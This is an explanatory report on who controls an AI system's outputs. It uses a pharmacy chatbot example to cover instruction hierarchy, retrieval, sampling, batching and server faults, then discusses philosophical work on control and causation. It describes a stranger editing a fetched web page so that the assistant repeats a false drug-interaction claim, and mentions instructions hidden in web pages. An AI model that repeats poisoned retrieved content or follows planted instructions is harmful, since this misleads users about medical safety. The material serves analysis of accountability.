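# Human control over AI outputs that depend on shared infrastructure, data and conditions

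## What an AI output depends on, and who supplies each part

Human control over AI outputs is the extent to which people and organisations can determine what an AI system produces. An output here is the text, image or action that a deployed system produces in response to one request. The extent of this control is hard to determine because no single person or organisation supplies everything an output depends on. One company trains the model, another often builds the service, a third may own the computers, and much of the material comes from people who have never heard of any of these companies.

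The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The operator builds a service on the model and offers it to users, who send the requests. The host, which may be the developer, runs the model on its computers. Companies use these words differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, uses "developer" for a customer who builds on OpenAI's models, which this report calls an operator. *Claude's Constitution*, a similar document from Anthropic, lists Anthropic, operators and end users as the parties the model should serve. It does not list hosts, presumably because a host gives the model no instructions.

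Suppose a pharmacy offers an assistant on its website. Another company trained the model behind it, which runs on servers the pharmacy rents from a third company. This arrangement is fairly ordinary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a customer service chatbot that runs on another company's model as its example of deployment. Now suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together, and it wrongly says they are.

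### From the question to the answer

The customer's question is only a small part of the text that reaches the model. The pharmacy's software puts a system prompt in front of it, with standing instructions such as "answer briefly" or "look up interactions before replying". The developer may add its own instructions. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with fixed rules first, then system messages that only OpenAI can write, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Operators may not know that a system message exists, and users may not know about either the system message or the operator's instructions. In a very long ChatGPT conversation, the software also cuts part of the history, which can include the customer's own words, and the user may not know which part was cut.

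Many assistants also fetch documents while they work, which engineers call retrieval. The model sends a request to a tool, such as a program that loads web pages, and the software adds the result to the model's input. For the pharmacy, the result might be a public page on drug interactions. OpenAI gives fetched text no authority by default, so a model that follows this rule should ignore instructions hidden in a web page. But the rule doesn't cover factual errors, such as a page that wrongly lists two medicines as compatible, and the pharmacy wants the assistant to rely on the page's facts.

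Software then splits the assembled text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model. The model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection inside it. Bengio and colleagues describe two stages of training that determine the weights. In pre-training, the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of examples, largely gathered from across the internet, for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's predictions are wrong. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

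A developer chooses the training data, method and rewards, and these determine the weights, but nobody works the weights out by hand. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models still depart from the behaviour it wants. Training can lag behind a change in the rules, it can accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong behaviour in new situations. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. Models therefore follow the ranking of instructions only as well as training has taught them to.

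Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the assistant's answer has reached "these two medicines are", and only two next tokens are possible: "not", with a score of 5, and "safe", with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, "safe" has a probability of about 5%. At a temperature of 2 that rises to about 18%, and at 0.5 it falls to about 0.2%. At temperature 0 the software skips the formula and always takes the token with the highest score.

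At any other temperature, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after removing the least likely tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one way to do this, top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. With a threshold of 0.99, top-p sampling would remove "safe" at a temperature of 0.5 but keep it at 1. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one, so if "safe" is chosen early, every later token depends partly on it. Many recent models also generate reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI may withhold that reasoning from both operators and users, except in summary.

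How much of this an operator can adjust varies by company and model. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists a temperature setting from 0 to 2. Operators can also raise or lower a chosen token's score, which at the extremes forces or bans the token, and can request the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Newer reasoning models may not support every setting. Anthropic has been removing such settings. In August 2025, according to the company's *Release Notes*, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted a temperature or a top-p threshold but not both. Claude Opus 5 rejects any value other than the default for either, according to Anthropic's 2026 guide for customers changing models. Operators can still choose how much effort the model spends on a request, which affects how much it reasons but does not directly control how the software picks among the candidate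 tokens.

The server that does all this handles other people's requests at the same time, and it computes many requests together as a batch to save time. The other requests in the batch can change the answer the pharmacy's customer gets, even though in principle they should make no difference. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. The number of requests arriving at that moment changes the size of the batch, which can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The scores therefore shift slightly with the traffic, and answers can vary even at temperature 0, although no one else's words leak into them. When two tokens are nearly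 tied, a tiny shift can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

Besides batching, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Vosti* that both can alter the scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips can also change responses.

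More software usually sits between the model and the customer. An operator can have a moderation program score or block the finished text. The product around the model also has its own settings, and changing them can do as much damage as changing the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports on three product changes, one of them to reasoning effort, that made Anthropic's coding tool worse for different groups of users at different times, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

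### Who can set, block and observe each part

The table covers the usual arrangement, in which an operator pays for access to a model it can't download. Setting a part means choosing what it will be, while blocking it means only stopping or bypassing it, without choosing what the model would otherwise have produced.

| Part | Who can set it | Who can only block or avoid it | Who can observe it | What no party sets |
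|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | User | Operator and developer, with filters | User and operator; developer, within its privacy rules | Nothing |
| System prompt and developer's added instructions | Operator and developer, each for its own text | Developer, through rules that operators can't override | Each author sees its own text; users usually see neither | Nothing |
| Fetched page | The page's author; the operator chooses tools and sources | Operator | Operator; anyone, if the page is public | The sum of what strangers have written |
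| Training data | Many authors write it; the developer selects from it | Developer, by leaving a text out | Developer, in part | The whole body of text that was there to collect |
| Weights | Developer, through training | Operator, by choosing another model | Developer | In practice, the value of any single weight |
| Scores for the next token | Operator can shift some of them, on some models | Nobody directly | Developer or host; operator sees the top few, on some models | The scores that follow from the text and the weights |
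| Choice of token | Developer sets the method; operator sets the temperature, on some models | Operator, by discarding the finished answer | User and operator see the token but rarely the odds | The random draw |
| Servers and routing | Host | Operator, by changing host | Host; operator sees at most a version label | Faults that nobody has found |
| Batch and server load | Host can limit the size | Operator, if it can get a server to itself | Host | Which requests arrive together |
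| Product settings and output filters | Operator and developer | User, by going elsewhere | Whoever runs them | Nothing |

Several of these cells change if the model's weights are public. The operator can then run the model on its own machines, becoming the host as well, and can retrain the weights if it has the skill and the money.

The customer sees the answer and almost nothing that led to it. The pharmacy sees its own instructions and the fetched page, but not the traffic on the server. The developer doesn't see everything either. Anthropic found in 2025 that its own privacy rules slowed its engineers down by limiting their access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong.

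### Three kinds of sharing

The parts that the pharmacy shares with other people are of three quite different kinds.

An AI output depends partly on infrastructure, which consists of the model's weights, the servers and the software that routes requests to particular machines. Many customers use the same copy, and its owner can change it for all of them at once, whether the change fixes a fault or introduces one.

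Data is shared in another way. Millions of people wrote the text that shaped the weights, and someone the pharmacy doesn't know wrote the page that the assistant fetched. Each author can change only their own contribution. The developer and the operator can choose which data to take in, but they don't write it.

Server load and the make-up of a batch are temporary. Nobody decides that the customer's question will arrive alongside forty others, and that batch no longer exists by the time the customer has read the answer. A host may still be able to remove the effect of a condition it can't choose. Qin and colleagues built server software that produced bit-for-bit identical scores in every variation of batching, splitting and reuse they tested, though it ran slower than the ordinary modes of the two systems they compared it with.

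### Four versions of the pharmacy's answer

The wrong answer about the two medicines could have had many causes. Four are enough to distinguish the parties involved, and the customer reads the same sentence in all four cases.

In version A, everything worked as designed. The system prompt was sensible, the fetched page was correct and the server had no faults. The model gave the wrong continuation a low probability, but random sampling happened to select it. If asked again, the assistant would most likely have given the right answer.

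In version B, the customer's request went to a misconfigured server. The weights were the ones the developer had tested, but an error on that machine raised the probability of tokens that should have been rare. The servers behind Claude had similar faults in August and September 2025. Anthropic reported that one misconfiguration put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A separate fault sent requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of those requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Some users were affected more than others because once a request had gone to the wrong server, that user's later requests tended to go there too. A smaller share of requests was misrouted on Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude.

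In version C, a stranger had altered the page's entry on the two medicines. It used to carry a warning, but that morning it listed them as compatible. The assistant fetched the page as the pharmacy had instructed and repeated what was on it. The stranger had no account with the pharmacy, the developer or the host, and didn't know that this customer would ask.

In version D, the developer knew that the model made mistakes of this kind, and it had a corrected version ready. Pre-training a model takes longer than a morning, but swapping one finished version for another takes much less, so the developer could have changed the model that morning. It left the old version running, and the customer got that version's answer.

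The pharmacy could have switched the assistant off in all four versions. If that is enough for control, the pharmacy controlled the answer every time, even when it could not have known that anything was wrong. If control means choosing what the answer will be, the stranger in version C perhaps has the best claim, and nobody in version A has an obvious one. The developer in version D could have changed what the customer read, but did nothing that morning. In which of these versions does anyone control the answer, and by what standard?

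## The argument that nobody controls the output

One possible answer is that nobody controls the pharmacy's answer in any of the four versions, because everyone involved relied on things they had no say over. Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. A person or organisation controls an event only if they control everything it depends on.
2. Every AI output depends on things that no developer, operator or user controls.
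3. So no developer, operator or user controls any AI output.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 2 is hard to dispute. Nobody chooses which requests reach a server together, and no company wrote all the text its model learned from. Engineers can remove some of these dependencies, as Qin and colleagues did with the effect of batching, but not all of them. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a laptop, at temperature 0 and with no internet connection, still relies on weights shaped by other people's writing and on the laptop working until the output is complete.

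Premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs. The argument would still work if each party lacked control over something, even if another party controlled it. The pharmacy doesn't control the weights, and the developer doesn't control the pharmacy's system prompt.

That leaves premise 1, which has some appeal. A passenger doesn't steer a car, because where it goes depends on the driver's hands. Philosophers have discussed ideas close to premise 1 for decades, mostly in arguments about moral responsibility, but they usually defend something narrower.

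### Where premise 1 comes from

Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) starts from the everyday idea that people don't deserve blame for what is beyond their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls this the Control Principle and states it as a matter of degree: we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. The principle limits moral judgement but doesn't define control.

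Nagel then looks for actions that depend on factors outside people's control, and finds them everywhere. One of his examples is a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death. If no child appears, he has only a little carelessness to regret. He is equally careless in both cases, but he has no control over whether a child appears. Nagel calls this luck in how actions turn out, and he describes three other kinds. People have luck in their circumstances. Someone who became an officer in a Nazi concentration camp might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power. People also have luck in their temperament and abilities, which Nagel calls constitutive luck, and in the earlier causes of their choices.

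Nagel examines the view that people deserve credit or blame only for the part of an event that they control. Applying it, he subtracts the results, then character, then circumstances, then the causes of the choice itself, until what a person can answer for shrinks to an "extensionless point". He concludes that almost nothing anyone does seems to be under their control. This comes close to premise 1, because it moves from "what I did depends on things I don't control" to "I don't control what I did". But Nagel presents the result as a paradox that he can't resolve. He also recognises narrower cases, such as physical force and involuntary movement, in which control is clearly absent and people ordinarily accept the excuse.

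In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994) reaches a similar conclusion through a regress. He starts from the claim that people act as they do because of the way they are, mentally speaking. To be truly responsible for an action, then, someone must be truly responsible for their own character and values, at least in certain crucial respects, and so must have chosen them. But they could only choose them in light of values they already had, which they must also have chosen in light of still earlier ones. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything. Randomness doesn't help, since people aren't responsible for random events that shaped them either. By "true" responsibility, Strawson means the kind that would make it at least intelligible for eternal punishment in hell to be just.

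Strawson's regress, like premise 1, assumes that someone who falls short with respect to what lies behind an event also falls short with respect to the event. Strawson requires much less than premise 1 does, though. He grants that what people do also depends on their height, their strength, and where and when they live, but he doesn't require them to be responsible for any of that. Beach (2012), in the dissertation *Moral Luck*, reads Strawson as requiring control over every aspect of the world that contributes to a trait such as bravery, which goes further than Strawson's own wording. Server traffic isn't part of anyone's mind, so it's not obvious that Strawson's regress applies to it.

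Michael Zimmerman describes almost exactly the requirement in premise 1, in order to reject it as a condition of responsibility. *Luck and moral responsibility* (Zimmerman 1987) distinguishes two notions of control, as quoted in the blog post *Michael J. Zimmerman and the Puzzle of Moral Luck and Responsibility* (2006). Someone has restricted control over an event if they "can bring about its occurrence and can also prevent its occurrence". They have unrestricted control if they have, or once had, restricted control both over the event and over "all those events on which its occurrence is contingent".

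The "and" in the definition of restricted control matters. Beach and Hales (2019), in *Moral Luck and Control*, both paraphrase the definition with "or", which would make restricted control very easy to have. A customer who can stop the pharmacy's assistant by closing the page would then control its answer, even if they couldn't get it to give any particular answer.

### Raising an arm

Suppose someone raises an arm to ask a question. The arm goes up only if their blood carries oxygen, the nerves between their spine and shoulder are intact, and their heart keeps beating. Gravity affects how high a given effort lifts it. The person controls none of these conditions, so if premise 1 is true, they don't control whether their arm goes up.

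The arm example depends on past events, including the person's own birth, as well as on standing conditions such as gravity and oxygen, so it still applies if Zimmerman's definition covers only events. Beach gives the example of a late cup of coffee. He can have one or not, but he had no control over whether he was born, or over whether coffee evolved into something people could drink. He concludes that no finite being has unrestricted control over anything. He also considers a version that counts only causes from the present moment onwards, but doesn't expect it to do any better. In the arm example, the person would still depend on their next heartbeat, which they don't control.

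So premise 1 rules out control over ordinary bodily action as well as over AI outputs. It applies as much to a handwritten letter as to a chatbot's answer, so it can't show that the chatbot's answer is harder to control. The details about batches, weights and sampling are unnecessary to the argument, since the operator's dependence on oxygen would lead to the same conclusion.

Unlike oxygen and gravity, the load on a server changes from one minute to the next, and the pharmacy can't see it. This difference may well matter, but anyone who replies by citing it has given up premise 1. They now think that depending on something can remove control if that thing is unsteady or hidden, but need not if it is steady.

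### Accepting the result

Some philosophers accept conclusions this sweeping. Strawson does, at least about true responsibility, and so does Neil Levy. According to Hill, in *What's Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, Levy argues that every morally significant act involves constitutive luck, luck at the time of acting, or both, and that either kind rules out responsibility, so nobody is ever responsible for anything. Hill thinks both premises are false, partly because some morally significant events involve neither kind of luck.

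Strawson's and Levy's arguments apply to everyone, not just AI developers. If either is right, the developer isn't responsible for what its model told the pharmacy's customer, but neither would a pharmacist be who gave the same wrong advice in person, or someone who poisoned the customer on purpose.

Neither Strawson nor Levy needs premise 1. They deny that people are responsible, but people could lack responsibility and still control their arms in the everyday sense. Strawson says that people can change themselves in certain respects, and denies only that they can do so in a way that makes them truly responsible for how they are. According to Hales, Levy thinks control consists of having causal influence over an outcome and knowing that, and how, it responds to what one does. Most people who raise an arm at a meeting seem to meet both conditions.

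Strawson also admits that many institutions of reward and punishment seem indispensable in practice, whatever his argument shows about their ultimate justice. The idea of control is similarly hard to do without. A pharmacist who finds Strawson convincing still has to decide whom to phone when the assistant starts giving wrong answers, and the claim that nobody controls anything doesn't help with that decision.

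### Rejecting premise 1

Zimmerman himself criticizes an argument about luck. It holds that people are responsible for an event only if the event wasn't a matter of luck, that every event is a matter of luck, and therefore that nobody is responsible for any event. Luck here means being beyond someone's control, so whether the premises are true depends on which kind of control is meant. If it is restricted control, the second premise is false, because people can often both bring about an event and prevent it. If it is unrestricted control, the second premise is true, but Zimmerman rejects the first because he denies that responsibility requires that much control.

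The argument about AI outputs has much the same fault. Let $R(x,e)$ mean that $x$ has restricted control over event $e$, let $U(x,e)$ mean that $x$ has unrestricted control over it, and let $D(e)$ be the set of all the events that $e$ is contingent on. Leaving aside control that someone had only in the past, Zimmerman's definition becomes

$$U(x,e) \iff R(x,e) \text{ and } R(x,d) \text{ for every } d \in D(e)$$

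Under Premise 2, every output has at least one $d$ that the developer, operator or user doesn't control, so $U$ is false for every output. But $R(x,e)$ is a separate condition that can be true when the rest of the right-hand side is false. The argument therefore proves that nobody has unrestricted control over an output. It doesn't prove that nobody can bring about or prevent an output, which is the claim that would worry a regulator or a pharmacist.

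Hales and Beach disagree about little, as their remarks on coffee show. Hales says that people typically have a great deal of control over making coffee, since boiling the water and grinding the beans make a hot cup likely. Beach says that he lacks unrestricted control over having a cup. Both are right, since a person can have a great deal of control without having unrestricted control.

John Martin Fischer, another philosopher of free will, rejects the demand for what he calls total control. In an interview with Marshall, *deep control death and co*, he compared the demand to a child who never stops asking "why?" He would rather reject the requirement that people have caused themselves as too strict than conclude that nobody is responsible. Fischer admits that it's hard to explain exactly what the mistake is, and that some people don't see one. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's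 Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman argues that some parts of common sense support Strawson's demand for self-creation while others contradict it, which weakens the case for the demand.

Nagel anticipated this kind of reply. In his view, counterexamples can't refute the control condition on blame, because it isn't a theory built from a few clear cases. Each time we notice a new way in which someone lacked control, we feel again that it bears on whether to blame them. He also complains that those who simply reject the sceptical conclusion don't explain why the doubt arises.

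His point about blame has some force, but much less when applied to control itself. Few people who learn that an arm needs oxygen start to wonder whether its owner really raised it. Doubts about control are fairly easy to explain. Some dependencies do take control away, as bad brakes do for a driver, and it's easy to assume from those cases that any dependency would.

### Which dependencies defeat control

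Premise 1 holds only as the weaker claim that some, but not all, dependencies remove a person's control over an event. A person can't raise their arm if a doctor has numbed its nerves or someone stronger is holding it down. They can raise it if the nerves work and nobody is holding the arm down, even though they never chose to have nerves.

Fischer's chapter in *Four Views on Free Will* (by Fischer, Kane and colleagues) contrasts two choices. In one, a neuroscientist secretly uses a laser beam on someone's brain to produce a choice. In the other, someone decides in the usual way to go to a film instead of a lecture. Both choices stem from earlier events that the chooser didn't pick. A compatibilist, who thinks people can be free even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do, says that only the laser takes away the person's freedom.

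The Consequence Argument is a serious challenge to this. If the past and the laws of nature together fix every choice, and nobody can change either, then nobody could ever have chosen otherwise, and the past seems rather like the laser. Fischer finds the argument highly plausible, but he responds that people can be responsible even if they couldn't have done otherwise. Whether or not his response succeeds, the challenge applies to arms as well as to AI outputs, so it gives no reason to treat the load on a server differently from oxygen.

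Once the weaker claim replaces premise 1, premise 2 no longer leads to the conclusion. Someone who points to a thing the pharmacy doesn't control must also show that this particular thing defeats the pharmacy's control over the output, which may be true of some dependencies but not others.

Beach himself argues that an agent has the kind of control that responsibility requires if she controls what she chooses from the options open to her, even though she didn't choose those options. An operator is often in this position. It picks a model from a list it didn't write and, where the developer allows it, a temperature from a range it didn't set. But such choices matter little if they don't have the effect the operator has reason to expect.

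In version A, where sampling happened to select an unlikely token, temperature does have the expected effect. The pharmacy can't choose the random draw, but it can make a bad one rare by lowering the temperature.

In version B, suppose the misconfigured server raises the score for "safe" from 2 to 6, while "not" stays at 5. At a temperature of 1, the assistant picks "safe", the wrong answer, about 73% of the time. This rises to about 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and 100% at 0. Lowering the temperature worked as a precaution in version A, but here it makes the error more likely, and the pharmacy can't tell from a single answer which situation it is in.

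Premise 1 does not distinguish the two versions. The pharmacy controlled neither the random draw nor the server, so on premise 1 it controlled neither answer, and it wouldn't have controlled a correct answer either. Restricted control does not distinguish them either. In both versions, the pharmacy could have prevented the wrong answer by switching the assistant off, and it could have produced any answer it liked by programming in a fixed reply. To tell the versions apart, one has to sort the dependencies by how the random draw and the faulty server each affect the choices the pharmacy has left. The host's engineers could find and repair a fault in version B, but they would find nothing wrong in version A.

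## Causes and background conditions

When a customer asks the pharmacy's AI assistant for the opening hours and gets them, most people would say that the question caused the answer and the electricity in the data centre merely allowed it. Yet the answer depended on both, since a power cut would have prevented it. If there is a real difference between causes and background conditions, it might help to sort the things an output depends on. Electricity would then count as a background condition, like the oxygen a person needs to raise an arm.

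### Mill's objection

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill denied that there was a real difference between causes and background conditions. In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*, he argued that an event rarely follows from any single earlier fact. If someone eats a certain dish and dies, people call the dish the cause, but the death also required a particular constitution and state of health. For Mill, the real cause is the whole set of conditions, including negative ones such as the absence of anything that would have prevented the death.

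Mill also explains why people still single out one condition as the cause. Most conditions are lasting states, but eating the dish is an event, and the effect begins once that event happens. In the same way, the electricity had been on for months when the customer's question arrived, and the answer came seconds later. But the last condition to arrive isn't more closely related to the effect than the others. When a chairman's casting vote passes a measure, it contributes no more than any other vote in favour, though people who want to hold the chairman responsible may call it the cause.

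People do not always choose the last event as the cause. Mill lists the conditions for a stone to sink in water, such as the earth's pull and a stone denser than water, and finds that people could properly call almost any of them the cause. He calls the selection "capricious" and sees no scientific ground for it.

Versions B and C of the pharmacy case support Mill's claim that people don't always call the last event the cause. In B, a misconfigured server made the wrong answer likely, and in C, a stranger had altered the page that the assistant read. The customer's question came later in both cases, yet hardly anyone would say that it caused the error. Mill thinks people name whichever condition is most conspicuous or matters most to their point, but he doesn't explain why people with quite different purposes would agree on the server in B and the page in C.

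### Abnormal factors and deliberate acts

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that the everyday distinction had rules, and that courts rely on them. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, reduces their account to three requirements. A factor without which the effect would not have happened counts as a cause only if:

1. It is a voluntary human act or an abnormal condition, meaning one that isn't part of the usual state or working of the thing in question.
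2. If it is a condition, it is abnormal in that situation and from the inquirer's point of view.
3. No later act or coincidence defeats its connection with the effect.

When an arsonist burns down a house, the arsonist's act is a cause and the oxygen is a mere condition. But in a laboratory designed to keep oxygen out, oxygen can be the cause of a fire. What counts as the cause also depends on who is asking. A peasant may blame a famine on drought, while a world food authority blames the government's failure to store grain. A later event can also prevent an earlier act from counting as the cause of a harm. If A knocks B down and a falling tree then kills B, A has caused the bruises but not the death.

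On an ordinary day, these requirements support the common view of the assistant, because asking a question is a voluntary act and everything else is normal. *Causing Things and Doing Things* discusses such cases, in which an act needs only normal conditions to have its effect. They seem like less direct versions of pushing or bending something by hand.

In version B, the server is like the oxygen in the laboratory. Nobody mentions a server that is working, but a misconfigured one is abnormal and so becomes a cause. The customer's question is still a voluntary act, but the request reached the faulty machine through an unlikely coincidence that the customer didn't foresee. That coincidence prevents the question from counting as a cause, just as the tree prevents A's act from counting as one.

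Version C is harder. The stranger's edit was voluntary, and nothing that happened later stops it from being a cause of the wrong answer. The pharmacy had also acted voluntarily when it told the assistant to rely on that page. Whether that instruction is still a cause, despite the edit, depends on what the pharmacy could expect. Hart and Honoré hold that someone who lights a fire knowing that a hurricane is forecast has still caused the damage when the wind spreads the fire. Lipton adds that a person who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York is a cause of its loss despite the thief. The instruction therefore remains a cause if the pharmacy knew that strangers often vandalise pages of this kind, but not if such edits were unheard of.

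Lipton thinks these requirements exclude some causes and admit some things that aren't causes. Sunlight causes a rock to warm even though sunlight is normal, and pneumonia can cause an elderly person's death even though many elderly people die of it. On the other hand, suppose a driver speeds, slows to a normal speed and then hits a lorry at a junction. Without the speeding, the car would have reached the junction at a different time and missed the lorry. But the speeding didn't make an accident more likely, and Lipton takes that to be why it isn't a cause. Similarly, suppose the pharmacy's customer spent a minute looking for the packet before typing, and would otherwise have reached a working server instead of the faulty one. The delay was necessary for the wrong answer but didn't make one more likely.

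Experiments support Hart and Honoré on abnormality, at least where an effect needs two factors together. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* describes a scenario in which administrative staff may take pens from a secretary's desk but faculty may not. Someone from each group takes one, and the secretary then can't write down an important message. People rate the faculty member's act as more of a cause. They also choose a rare factor over a common one, such as lightning over dry leaves in a forest fire. When either factor would have been enough alone, people instead favour the more normal one.

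Icard and colleagues, whose work Woodward discusses, proposed a formula that reproduces both patterns. If an effect occurs exactly when $C$ and $A$ are both present, the strength of $C$ is

$$\kappa(C) = 1 - P(C) + P(A)\,P(C)$$

The first part, $1-P(C)$, reflects how necessary $C$ is, and the rest reflects how often adding $C$ would be enough. Suppose the assistant gives the wrong answer exactly when the server is faulty and the power is on. If the server is faulty for 2% of requests and the power is on 99.9% of the time, the fault scores almost 1 and the power about 0.02. People may well be less capricious than Mill thought in choosing which condition to call the cause.

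One purpose Woodward considers for such choices is identifying the factor that it would be best to change. In version B, repairing the server would clearly be better than cutting the power. If the choices serve this purpose, causal talk is a fair guide to control. But Kronfeldner (2014), writing about causal selection in the life sciences, argues that people often favour the causes they are willing to control, rather than those they are able to control. A pharmacy that doesn't want to give up a convenient source may blame the stranger for the wrong answer, even though it could switch sources far more easily than it could stop strangers from editing this one.

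### Mackie's causal field

*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) discusses investigators who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. But it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient, and other sets would also have been sufficient. Mackie calls this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

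$A$ is an INUS condition of $P$ if "$AX$ or $Y$" is necessary and sufficient for $P$, while neither $A$ nor $X$ is sufficient alone. In version B, $A$ is the faulty server, and $X$ is the rest of what was needed, including the question, the electricity and the random draw. $Y$ is the other ways of getting the same wrong answer, such as an altered page. The electricity is also an INUS condition, so the definition doesn't by itself distinguish it from the server.

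Mackie uses the term "causal field" for the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. Suppose a man who has been exposed to radiation develops skin cancer. The radiation may be the cause if the question is why he has cancer now and didn't before. But if the question is why he has it when other men with the same exposure don't, the radiation is part of the field and can't be the cause, because it is present in every case.

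People who say that the prompt caused the answer are usually comparing requests to a working service. The power is on for all of them, so it can't explain why the answers differ. If the comparison also includes requests made during power cuts, the power supply can explain why some requests get no answer.

The fields are different in versions B and C. If the pharmacy compares everyone who asked about the two medicines that week, they all asked the same question, so the faulty server makes the difference. An engineer who looks only at requests for this answer on the faulty server will find that some were still answered correctly, and that the random draw separates them from the rest. In version C, comparing this morning with yesterday points to the stranger's edit, while comparing the pharmacy with a competitor that checks two sources points to the pharmacy's reliance on one.

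Both of those last answers are correct, though in a dispute the pharmacy would presumably prefer the first and the customer the second. Mackie admits that it is generally arbitrary whether a feature belongs to the field or counts as a possible cause, although it can't be both at once. So Mill was right that purposes influence the choice. But once someone has chosen a comparison, the differences between the cases are a matter of fact.

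Identifying a cause within a field of cases doesn't show how much control it gives anyone. If the field includes power cuts, the host's switch is a cause of whether an answer appears, but the host can't use it to change the answer from "safe" to "not safe".

### Stability and specificity

Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, describes features that causal relationships have to different degrees, including stability and specificity. Stability is how far a relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. Specificity is roughly how finely changes in the cause change the effect. *Causal selection in context* (2025) credits C. Kenneth Waters with an influential version of specificity, in which a maximally specific cause has several states that each produce one distinct state of the effect, or close to one.

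Electricity is a very stable cause, because cutting the power stops any model from answering, whatever the prompt, temperature or fetched page. But it isn't specific, because it only affects whether there is an answer. The prompt is much more specific, since different questions get different answers. It is also less stable, because the same question can get a different answer if the model, system prompt or page changes. In version B the usual link between a question and its answer fails on one server, and in version C it fails when the page changes.

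Biologists similarly distinguish causes that instruct a process from causes that only "permit" it. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, discusses cases in which the presence of a single protein triggers the formation of a whole body part, yet biologists call the protein permissive. Ross, in *Causal Control*, argues that medical researchers select the causes of a disease by the type of control those causes offer over it, and that this selection isn't arbitrary. When people say that the electricity merely allowed an AI's answer, they may be making a similar judgement about what they could do by changing the electricity.

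### Specificity in bits

Griffiths and colleagues proposed a way to measure specificity in *Measuring causal specificity* (2015). Their measure is the mutual information between interventions on a cause and the resulting effect:

$$I(\hat{C};E) = \sum_{c,e} p(\hat{c})\,p(e\mid\hat{c})\,\log_2\frac{p(e\mid\hat{c})}{p(e)}$$

The hat means someone sets the cause to a value instead of just observing it. The distinction matters because two things can vary together without either affecting the other, as a flash of lightning and the sound of thunder do. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

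Suppose there are four equally likely prompts and each yields a different answer. Each prompt has a probability of 1/4 and makes its own answer certain, where otherwise that answer would have had a probability of 1/4. The logarithm is therefore $\log_2 4 = 2$ in every case, and the total is 2 bits. Now keep one prompt and vary the power. "On" gives the answer and "off" gives nothing, so if the two are equally likely, the total is 1 bit. If the power is on 99.9% of the time, it falls to

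$$0.999\log_2\frac{1}{0.999} + 0.001\log_2\frac{1}{0.001} \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

These figures fit the ordinary judgement, but they depend on the weights, meaning the probabilities given to each state of the cause. The power's score drops from 1 bit at even weights to 0.011 at uneven ones, although its effect on the servers is the same. The prompt's score also falls, from 2 bits to about 0.24, if 97% of customers ask one question and 1% ask each of the other three. That is well below the power's score at even weights. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. Someone could apparently rank electricity above prompts just by choosing suitable weights.

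The objection is right that no single score is correct, but different weights suit different questions. Actual frequencies show how much of the variation in past answers came from each factor. What would happen if someone changed a factor seems more relevant to control, even if people rarely change it. For example, a customer who always asks the same question could still ask another. Woodward makes a related point that how likely a poison is to kill someone who swallows it doesn't depend on how often people swallow it.

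A factor that can produce only $n$ distinct effects can score at most $\log_2 n$ bits, whatever weights are chosen. The power supply may have hundreds of voltage levels, but if they lead only to an answer or no answer, it can score at most 1 bit. The four prompts can score up to 2 bits. The maximum still depends on which outputs count as distinct, for example whether two wordings of the same warning are one answer or two.

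Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, points out that "specificity" can refer to at least two concepts, and that most measures capture only one. Suppose each of the four questions has two wordings that get the same answer. With eight equally likely prompts and four answers, the mutual information is still 2 bits, but the relationship is no longer one-to-one. This is hardly a defect for control, since a customer who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together is better off if the wording makes no difference.

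### Instructions and internal states

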